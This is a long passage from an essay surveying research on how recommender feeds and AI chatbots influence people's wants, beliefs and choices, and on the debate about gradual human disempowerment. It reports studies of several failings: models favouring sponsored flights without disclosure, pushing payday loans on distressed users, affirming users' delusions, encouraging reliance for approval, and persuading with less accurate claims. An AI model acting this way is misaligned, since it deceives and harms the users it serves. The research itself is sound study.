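Later work has tried to turn such distinctions into limits designers could apply. Kanwal and Tran's influence budget restricts how far a system may move someone from a comparison path. They suggest measuring hidden preferences by the choices people make in a fixed situation. For example, an app could offer Nadia the same ten videos every few months and check whether her choices had changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who respond to their recommendations, and compares policies by how far opinions drift and how well they serve the user. These are models, so they can't show how much influence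 existing feeds have.

### Experiments on real feeds

The largest test took place during the 2020 American election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to give some consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithm. The experiment lasted three months and included more than 20,000 people on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political posts, but the researchers found no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

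Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect in a smaller experiment on X, formerly Twitter, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They used a browser extension to move hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. This changed how warmly people felt towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose the ranking themselves, so the result shows that a feed can affect such feelings, but not that X's own ranking did.

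Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's feed ranking without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

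Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as at Meta, but switching it on did. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had started with the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. A combined measure of political attitudes moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly enough to take someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change.

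What people saw changed much more. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. The average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect ran in only one direction because of the accounts people follow. After switching the algorithm on, people became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had then gone back to the chronological feed, the share of its posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than if they had never left it. The algorithm had partly shaped the list of followed accounts that the chronological feed relies on, even though that list looks like a record of a person's own choices. An experiment that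 turns off a feed people have used for years may therefore be measuring how long its influence lasts.

This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and may respond differently to an algorithm. The effect also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, which fits Mercier's view that persuasion works best on people already inclined to agree.

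None of these experiments tested whether a system gains by making its users predictable. X's ranking may have favoured conservative posts because they held attention, because of how engineers designed the ranking, or for some other reason. The experiments also compared feeds within platforms where most other people still used the algorithm. If people write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them, those posts reach users of both feeds, so the comparison misses that effect. The studies of television commercials similarly missed any effect of commercial culture as a whole.

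### Galbraith's firm and the platform

In *Consumer Sovereignty in the Digital Society*, Chirat (2024) argues that behavioural advertising, which uses records of what people do online to choose which advertisements they see, strengthens both the dependence effect and the revised sequence. He considers the economy of digital platforms a mature form of the industrial system that Galbraith described. In an earlier version of the chapter (2022), he says one important difference is that platforms have largely taken over from manufacturers in directing the economy's resources.

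The case for the dependence effect is fairly strong, at least in principle. Nadia's app satisfies a want for football that it helped to produce, and the records it collects in the process help it to increase that want. Galbraith's advertisers had no such close link between satisfying wants and producing them.

The revised sequence fits less well. Ford had to sell the Mustang because it had spent years and millions of dollars on that one car. The app has no such commitment to football, and if Nadia had been easier to interest in opera, it would have shown her opera. A manufacturer that advertises on the platform may still be following Galbraith's sequence, but so may its rivals, who can buy the same advertising. The platform earns money whichever of them wins, as long as people keep looking. Hayek's point that no single producer decides what people want therefore still applies to most products,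 but it gives little reassurance about a platform that influences how all its users spend their evenings.

### A small push on many people

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) define automated influence as the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with interventions meant to shape their behaviour. They doubt that the right complaint about it is the usual one, that it manipulates people and leaves them under something like remote control.

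Benn and Lazar accept that influence is manipulative if it undermines someone's ability to choose in line with their own goals, for instance by exploiting a bias. Some online advertising does this. A company may send an anxious person and a confident one different messages about the same product, and either might resist if they knew this. But ordinary advertising exploits biases too, and most targeting is only used to choose which product to show to whom. In their reading of the evidence, online advertising rarely changes what a given person does, and it has less effect when more is at stake. The technology companies' large profits aren't evidence of a greater effect, because advertisers would need to use sites with so many visitors even without targeting.

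They are similarly sceptical that these companies exploit each user by taking personal data, because one person's data is worth almost nothing and the person gets free services in return. They are concerned instead that the combined data of millions of people gives a few companies wealth, knowledge and power that the public never agreed to give them.

Benn and Lazar apply the same reasoning to manipulation. If a political message changes the vote of one person in 200, hardly anyone who sees it has much to complain about, but if four million voters see it, it changes 20,000 votes, which can decide a close election. They call this stochastic manipulation. They argue that it wrongs each individual only slightly, because an attempt that will probably fail shows less disrespect than one that is sure to succeed. But they also argue that it gives whoever controls it far too much power over the group.

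Competition could weaken this argument as it applies to advertisements, since rival campaigns can buy the same tools and may cancel each other out. That objection does not apply to the ranking of the feed, which only the platform controls. The experiment on X found the kind of effect described in the argument, a shift too small to notice in any one person but in the same direction across many people.

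Benn and Lazar think that attempts to influence people do damage even when they fail. Citizens who believe that software controls their opponents' opinions have little reason to argue with those opponents, and only the companies know how true that belief is. They also think that the worst manipulation online comes from other people, and that recommender systems help these manipulators find an audience because their lies and provocations hold attention.

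Benn and Lazar see no easy remedy for that last problem. A platform could promote accurate posts over engaging ones, but its managers would then decide what hundreds of millions of people ought to read. Their deepest objection is that these companies already exercise this kind of power without legitimate authority, and the remedy would give them more power.

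## Since 2022: chatbots that persuade, advise and advertise

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people now ask chatbots how to vote, what to buy and what to write to a partner after a quarrel. Unlike a recommender system, which mostly ranks what other people have already made, a chatbot writes new text for one reader and can respond to that reader's objections.

### Beliefs, choices and wants

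Suppose Daniel wants a quiet week by the sea and asks a chatbot where to go. If it tells him the beach he had in mind is crowded in August, he may book another one. His belief has changed, but he wants quiet as much as before. If it lists three hotels and leaves out forty, it may change his choice without changing what he wants. It would change what he wants if, for example, a year of conversations about travel left him bored by quiet beaches and keen on expensive resorts.

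In the thermostat comparison, a short list is like a dial with some settings missing, but Daniel still turns it himself. If his want has been changed, something else has turned the dial.

All three changes can end in the same booking, so researchers can't tell them apart from purchase records alone. They could correct Daniel's belief or show him the full list, and see whether he goes back to the quiet beach. A new want would remain after both, and would also affect what he does when no chatbot is involved, which is how Bowles distinguished a change of preference from a change of behaviour. None of the studies below tested all of this. Most measured beliefs or choices, which may lead to new wants later, since repeated behaviour can produce preferences.

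### Arguing about politics with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Science*, describes a study in which almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no such conversation.

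On average across conditions, the conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with the control group. It was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters during real election campaigns, in a study that Nature published in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans each talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Waldron reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In experiments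 with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

These effects are large for politics. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They also report that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. A chatbot arguing about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, they report, had a much larger effect than those arguing about Harris and Trump. Ordinary campaigns also change more minds when voters have no party label to rely on.

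A ten-point shift in attitude is different from ten per cent of people changing their vote, though the figures happen to be close in this case. Rand told AFP, in The Star's *Studies* (2025), that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed which candidate they intended to vote for, as did about one in 25 in the United States. He added that intentions are not the same as votes.

The participants had also signed up for a study and knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. A voter at home can close the chat or read the other side's arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long political argument full of facts.

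Chatbots may not be more persuasive than people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites an analysis by Huang and Wang that combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants in total. AI and human persuaders did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, and AI did slightly worse at changing what people intended to do. But a chatbot could spend nine minutes with each of several million voters, and no party has enough well-informed volunteers to do that.

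### Facts and personal details

Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. Software that adapts its argument to each person might seem to make this more achievable, so it matters how much more persuasive the adaptation makes the argument.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization contributed little. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for holding it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. On average, this added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to give facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Some well-known psychological techniques, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's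 moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The main evidence to the contrary is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi and colleagues. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), that study found GPT-4 about 1.8 times as persuasive as human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent. The comparison changes both who is arguing and what they know, so it doesn't show how much the personal information contributed.

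Personalisation may matter more outside the laboratory, where an assistant that someone has used for two years may have information about what they earn, whom they envy and what they regretted buying. The models in these experiments had only a few facts about a stranger.

Hackenburg and colleagues got more from a different technique. They trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. A recommender system works similarly, but ranks items by whether the person will click. The technique added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models, and made a small one about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Since many groups could afford a small model, rival persuaders could all use the technique, which gives some support to Ingham's expectation that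 competition will limit each of them.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. But fabrication doesn't seem to be the reason people were persuaded, because a model told to fabricate information was no more convincing. Plausibly, people respond to reasons, as Mercier thinks, but can't check twenty-five claims in nine minutes.

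If facts are what persuade people, these experiments probably changed beliefs more than wants. A tenant who comes to support rent control after reading that it lowers rents already wanted lower rents. Some participants may also have changed their minds about what matters, but a single rating of a policy can't distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in wants.

### Advice in real conversations

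Most people go to a chatbot for help, and the company that runs it usually hasn't instructed it to change their minds. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied these ordinary exchanges in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

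They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might tell her that the forest is scrubland, press her into thinking that economic needs outweigh wildlife, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view. These categories roughly match changed beliefs, wants and choices.

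A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for instance, the assistant confirms a delusion or the user lets it make a moral judgement for them. Claude rated the conversations from "none" to "severe", and over 95% of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. For a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which people discussed far more often.

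In the typical severe case, the user brought a suspicion, such as that colleagues were spying on him, and the assistant kept agreeing but didn't invent anything. Other users asked the assistant to write romantic messages word for word and to tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. A few came back with regrets, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Such signs of actual harm were rarer still. The researchers found evidence of distorted beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no cases of distorted value judgements. Such cases may be extremely rare, but a search for regret would also miss people who had adopted the assistant's values, because they would have no reason to complain, just as Nadia has no complaint about football. These are the cases that matter most to the argument about wants.

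Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This matters because companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer and rewards the chatbot accordingly. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, so it did not reliably discourage such replies.

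A chatbot trained on approval may therefore learn to agree too readily or to take over decisions, without anyone intending it. The researchers found that disempowerment potential became more common during 2025 in conversations that users submitted with feedback. They don't know why, but a change in the mix of users who send feedback could explain it. They also acknowledge that some people simply like to defer.

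The definition assumes that people have values of their own for an assistant to respect or override. Sharma and colleagues say each person must discover these for themselves, which doesn't solve the regress problem. A woman who learned to love forests from a chatbot may be as attached to them as one who learned to from her father. But one can observe whether an assistant helps someone think about what she values or answers that question for her, and the researchers' rating scale distinguishes between the two.

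### An adviser that people stop checking

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, mathematically models how a person's relationship with an assistant develops, which a single week of transcripts can't show. In Oberman's example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way alone.

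The model uses ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly the assistant's message encourages reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose η is 0.1, δ is 0.02, and the driver follows none of the advice at first. After five rounds the driver follows it 39% of the time, and after ten rounds 60%, and the rate eventually levels off at 83%. If the assistant stopped encouraging reliance after ten rounds, the rate would take about 34 more rounds to halve.

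Whether an assistant gains by encouraging reliance depends on how long the relationship lasts. Suppose a flattering reply loses it one point of approval now, because the user wanted a plain answer, but adds a tenth of a point in every later round. The flattery increases total approval only if more than ten rounds remain. Oberman proves a more general version of this for an assistant that is rewarded for approval in each round. In one of his examples, the assistant does best by never encouraging reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but by encouraging it in sessions of sixteen.

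Some obvious safeguards are therefore weak. An inspector who checks each message for bad advice may find none, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. A company that measures an assistant's influence only once, before release, will miss what happens later. A fixed limit on influence works better, and clearing the assistant's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes what has already happened.

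Sharma and colleagues would not necessarily count the driver as disempowered. They say that someone who has satellite navigation and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but no power, since he still gets where he wants to go. Oberman defines a person's power as what they can still secure whatever the adviser says. By this definition, the driver has lost power even if every direction was correct, because the adviser could now send the car somewhere else. Oberman's definition seems better for judging who steers. Like Ingham's account of control, it depends on what would happen if the two parties wanted different things.

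The model leaves out much of how people use advice. A real driver may infer from a strange detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, whereas Oberman's driver either obeys or ignores the assistant. Nobody has measured η or δ for a real chatbot. Oberman also holds the person's goals fixed and leaves changes in them to later work. Even if the driver's destination had come entirely from a travel advertisement, he would still have lost the ability to reach it without help.

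### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI began showing advertisements on ChatGPT in early 2026. In February, Battelle (2026) described them in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* as harmless-looking sponsored links at the bottom of the chat. OpenAI chooses them by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier responses to advertisements, so a person looking for recipes may see ads for meal kits. OpenAI said advertisers would learn only totals, such as the number of clicks, and that advertising would not affect the answers.

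*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that OpenAI shows advertisements to eligible users of ChatGPT's free version and cheap "Go" plan, but not to users of its more expensive plans. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa examined the same two tiers in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026). Google puts advertisements above, below and sometimes within its AI summaries of search results, while Perplexity, an AI search company, says that sellers can't pay to appear among its related products.

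Maier and colleagues cite reports that the business was bringing in money at a rate of about $100 million a year within six weeks. By August OpenAI had changed its rules four times since March and was accepting some health and finance advertisements, according to Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). A month later, Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026) reported that advertisements were also becoming more common in American desktop users' conversations about shopping.

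In October OpenAI confirmed that it was testing advertisements that appear while users wait for an answer, according to *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026). *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was by then using a language model to infer what a user wanted from several turns of conversation before an auction chose the advertisement.

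A labelled link below an answer about tents mostly affects which tent someone buys. That person has already said what they want, so the link is probably further from Galbraith's idea of creating wants than a television commercial is. Advertising may have a larger effect on the company that runs the chatbot. A company that relies on advertising earns nothing extra when a user decides to stay at home and read, so it has some reason to prefer conversations that lead towards a purchase. Nobody has shown that OpenAI acts on this incentive, and it has committed not to by promising to keep advertising out of the answers.

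### Advertisements inside the answer

Tang, Sun and colleagues, in *Ads That Talk Back*, built the kind of chatbot that OpenAI says it won't build. It guessed users' interests from the conversation and worked suitable products into its replies. The advertisements lowered the quality of its answers by roughly 2% on certain benchmarks. In an experiment with 179 people, participants had trouble noticing the advertisements and preferred answers with hidden ones. This supports Crisp's point that a customer's satisfaction doesn't show that they would accept how a company influenced them.

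Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether existing models would favour a sponsor over a user. They assigned 23 models to help people book flights through a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but didn't require it.

In one test, models had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one that cost little more than half as much. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time. That figure is an average across richer and poorer users, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, while GPT-5.1 did so 50% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 28% of the time. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who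 seemed poor.

In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor and asked the model to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight 88% of the time across all conditions, and 94% of the time when it reasoned first and the user seemed poor. This is a much milder fault than the first, because the model can mention a flight without recommending it. In the condition with the 94% rate, only 18% of the responses that mentioned the sponsored flight described it more favourably than the user's choice, but 84% didn't disclose the sponsorship.

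The researchers found no false statements about the flights in any model's answers. A ban on lying would therefore have caught none of this.

The passengers were imaginary, so the 83% describes only what a model recommended. The price might stop a real traveller from buying. The figures also vary with how researchers count. When Maier and colleagues repeated the recommendation test with ten open models, the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which AI model classified the same replies.

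### Assistants that work for the buyer

Maier and colleagues also looked for a defence that ordinary users could use themselves. They added a sentence asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten open models, and from 53% to zero for two OpenAI models.

This is encouraging, but the table may not be the reason. The sentence also told the assistant to choose by price, and another version with a similar rule but no request for a table brought the open models down to 2.4%. So the experiment mainly shows that an assistant will follow a clear criterion when the user states one. Daniel can protect himself this way once he knows he wants the cheapest quiet hotel, but it helps less if he is asking the chatbot what sort of holiday he would enjoy.

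It may also fail people who are desperate. Maier and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, expensive loans, and then had a user describe money troubles. The ten open models named a payday lender or loan in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers point out that someone in that position is unlikely to ask for a comparison table.

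An assistant can make buyers less dependent on advertising when no sponsor interferes. It can compare forty hotels in seconds, read the cancellation terms and explain that two brands of painkiller contain the same drug. The companies Galbraith described relied partly on customers not having time to do this. If enough people used such assistants, a company would gain less from making its product look better than it is.

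Talking to a chatbot can also correct false beliefs. In an experiment that Science published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand had people talk to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Waldron describes a later study in which AI arguments reduced such beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments seem to have mattered more than any trust in machines.

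The ability behind these results is much the same as in the political experiments. The model quickly and politely produces relevant factual claims. Whether the conversation leaves someone better informed depends on who instructs the model and whether the claims are true.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

The European Union has made some of this illegal. Article 5 of its AI Act forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that influence people through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or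 social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a similarly harmful way.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

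The conditions don't cover most of what researchers have measured. A chatbot that openly argues for a candidate with accurate facts doesn't impair anyone's ability to decide. A hidden sponsorship may well be deceptive, but a court might not consider an overpriced flight a significant harm. Other consumer law may still apply. The payday loan recommendations look like a stronger case, since the harm is serious and the user's financial distress makes the recommendation dangerous.

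The ban also concerns decisions, and a person's wants can change without leading to a bad decision. If a year of conversations has given Daniel a taste for expensive resorts, he may book one fully informed, enjoy it and have nothing to report. To call this harm, a regulator would have to judge the booking by his earlier tastes.

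## Whether AI's influence on wants is a new loss or a continuation

Daniel could have picked up his taste for expensive resorts from a travel magazine, and hardly anyone would have called that a loss of human influence over society. Some writers on disempowerment think AI mainly continues what magazines, broadcasters and advertisers were already doing. Others expect a break once the economy and the state no longer need people. The old objection seems to support the first view, because it holds that people never steered society by their wants.

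### How much control people have now

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) defines permanent disempowerment as a condition in which humanity can no longer meaningfully influence the state or direction of civilisation. In a separate online discussion, one commenter objected that warnings of disempowerment imply that people have control today which they could lose, and that those who give the warnings define this control poorly.

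The commenter started from an extreme definition, under which humanity has control if whatever it unanimously chose would happen. Humanity seemed to lack control even under a much weaker definition. Most citizens of a democracy might want a company to shut down a data centre and stop running an AI model, but they couldn't reliably make that happen because the law protects the company. Even before AI played a part, companies ignored laws and a few people held much of the power.

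Another commenter replied that a very large majority that cared enough could get legislators to pass the necessary law. When such majorities fail, it is often because they include few powerful people, which is a problem of unequal power between humans. The first commenter answered that the same gap in power could soon open between people and AI, and that most people had already lost control.

This exchange is about whether people get what they want, and the arguments would be the same if every voter's opinion about data centres came from a rival company's advertising. By Ingham's test, those voters would still control the decision unless the rival could set their opinion at will. People therefore have less to lose because their present control is weak, but they still have some control to lose.

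A third commenter leaned towards the continuation view, if "AI" covers any technology that processes information, models people and helps turn money into influence. By that definition, opinion polls and mailing lists were early steps in the same direction. The commenter contrasted this with David Duvenaud's view that things change once people become redundant. Duvenaud is a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

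Another view is that the loss is real but ordinary. Commenting on Kulveit's 2025 forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that economic growth has often made a group lose relative power, as the aristocracy did in the Industrial Revolution, and that people generally don't think this is bad. The comparison has some force. But when aristocrats lost influence, other people gained it, and an aristocrat's grandchildren could still find work. Neither would be true if AI replaced everybody.

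### Worse outcomes and less freedom

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argues that we shouldn't describe fears about AI as fears of losing control over the future. He compares AI with the spread of farming, which in time brought settled life, new religions, more slavery and more disease. He thinks people's values changed largely because technology and the economy had changed first, and that greater tolerance of slavery or disease didn't cause the shift. No band of hunter-gatherers chose the result, and many hunter-gatherers would have hated it.

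Garfinkel distinguishes how good the future will be by present values from how free people are to choose it. He thinks AI could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the values of hunter-gatherers. But if hunter-gatherers had no real say in how farming changed the world, a bad future wouldn't by itself show that AI had taken away a freedom people used to have.

Someone objected that vegetarianism had for centuries been far more common in India than in southern China, although the two regions have fairly similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agreed that cultural differences can last a very long time, and added the example of Christian Europe and the Muslim Middle East, but he still thought technology mattered more in the long run. He guessed that if technology and the economy had not changed, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than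 half as much as it did.

His argument is strong against the belief that humanity used to choose its long-run direction. It is weaker against the warning about gradual disempowerment, much of which concerns smaller corrections. Customers who switch from coffee to tea change what importers order within months, and voters can remove a government within a few years. Early farmers could decide which field to plant, even though nobody had decided that there should be farming. AI could take away this everyday influence even if people never chose humanity's long-run direction.

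Someone discussing the question with Garfinkel realised that the answer also depends heavily on who "humanity" is. If it means people alive today, losing control may only mean that our descendants will want different things, which has always happened. If it means whoever is alive at the time, AI could leave those people with less say over their own lives than we have over ours, which would be a loss even if they shared all our values.

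AI might give people more freedom to choose the future than they have had before. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* observes that a person who receives a remote control for the universe isn't particularly empowered if nobody tells them what the buttons do. The first people to plant wheat were in that position, since they could not have foreseen the cities and epidemics that farming would lead to. A good forecasting system could show people some of the consequences of their choices. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said he expects society to get better at coordinating while people's influence declines, so a lot depends on which happens first.

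### Being needed

Duvenaud concedes a good deal to the continuation view. He said in the interview that people have only weak control over their governments, and that economic and cultural forces already push society towards results nobody would endorse. But he expects a break when states no longer need their citizens. Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, he argues, and "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He would not be very afraid of a government of machines that still depended on human workers, but would be much more afraid of a human dictator who didn't need any.

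This argument doesn't require people's wants to be their own. A farmer who needs a horse to pull his plough keeps it healthy however training has changed what it wants, and farmers kept far fewer horses once they had tractors.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about culture. It treats beliefs, habits and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit psychological weaknesses or because somebody enforces them. All have needed living people to carry them. If a belief did enough damage to a community, that community tended to lose out to others, and the belief disappeared with it. This loosely limited the harm a culture could do.

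Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he describes it, rejected both violence and sex. Their enemies rejected neither, and eventually destroyed them through a crusade and the Inquisition. The case shows that the limit is crude, because it removed a belief that made people easy to kill, which isn't the same as a belief that made them unhappy.

We can also infer very little from the limit about who formed people's wants. A culture could determine almost everything its members wanted and stay well within the limit, as long as enough of them ate, worked and raised children. So the limit doesn't refute the objector's claim that wants come from the system, but it does challenge the conclusion that AI takes nothing away. Even people who got all their wants from their culture would lose a protection if harmful ideas could spread without depending on people.

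Ideas have begun to spread partly through machines. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and his co-authors report that unrelated models, including one from Meta, fall into the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people passed it on because they found it interesting, but an idea that spread only between machines would not need to interest people.

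Some of the protection had weakened before AI. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that wealth lets societies survive bad ideas that would once have ruined them, and that a single global culture leaves fewer separate groups to compete. He credits the economist Robin Hanson with the worry that culture now drifts uncorrected. If they are right, AI continues an existing trend in this respect.

### Whether buyers can replace the old limit

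In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, AI risk researcher Tom Davidson (2025) agrees that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this constraint goes once AI does the work. But he thinks that if people still own most of the wealth, culture will still have to appeal to them as buyers. An ideology that calls for human extinction would sell badly because people have a strong instinct to stay alive. He also expects people to notice that those exploited by AI products do badly and lose status, and to copy those who do well by choosing better products.

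This is the consumer's veto again, and the old objection still applies. Culture helps shape both what buyers want and who seems to be doing well. A teenager who spends ten hours a day with an AI companion looks like a warning to his parents, but he may look normal to friends who do the same. Davidson's correction works best for harms that people recognise in any culture, such as hunger, illness and early death, and much less well for a slow change in what people think a good life is.

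A participant in a related discussion made a more hopeful argument. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostility to much of what it stood for, because no writer who flattered aristocrats was nearly as witty. If AI makes such scarce talent common, a small group with a pro-human message and a hundredth of the resources might produce material about as engaging as everybody else's, and people who find its message more appealing could choose it. This seems plausible for open arguments about how much power to give AI, but it depends on people still finding that message appealing after years with the alternatives.

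In reply to Davidson, Duvenaud said he expects someone to make culture that people like as long as they have money, but he thinks this will be a small niche beside a much larger and faster culture that machines make for one another. His early example of machines gaining from human attachment was OpenAI's attempt to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. So many users had formed intense relationships with the older model that the company relented. Duvenaud agreed that this wasn't disempowerment in itself, since people asked for GPT-4o and got it. It looks much like the dependence effect, because using the product had produced the want for more of it.

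Davidson also sketches how things could go wrong without AI systems deliberately seeking power, a scenario he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, companies and individuals who hand more decisions to AI get ahead of those who don't. People like to believe that what they do is sensible, so those who hand over more come to think that AI systems may as well pursue their own aims, or that what happens in twenty years isn't their concern. Most of them choose assistants that play down what people are losing, though some companies still offer truthful ones to those who want them. Bowles described the same kind of change in workers who become foremen and take on foremen's opinions.

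### A simple model

A small mathematical model can show more exactly where the two views differ. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Put Daniel's taste in holidays on a scale where 0 is a quiet beach, 1 is a luxury resort and −1 is a campsite with no running water. His want in the next period is

*w*(next) = *a·h* + *b·w* + *c·s*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

Here *h* is what his body and his own experience supply, such as that he sleeps well near quiet water, *w* is his present want, and *s* is where the surrounding system pushes him. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each counts.

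Suppose first that the system follows Daniel, so that *s* always equals *w*. The holiday trade offers him whatever he currently likes. If *a* is above zero, his want then settles at *h*, however large *c* is. Even a powerful system does no lasting harm here because it doesn't push his want toward a target of its own.

Now suppose the system has a fixed target *m*. His want settles at

(*a·h* + *c·m*) / (*a* + *c*).

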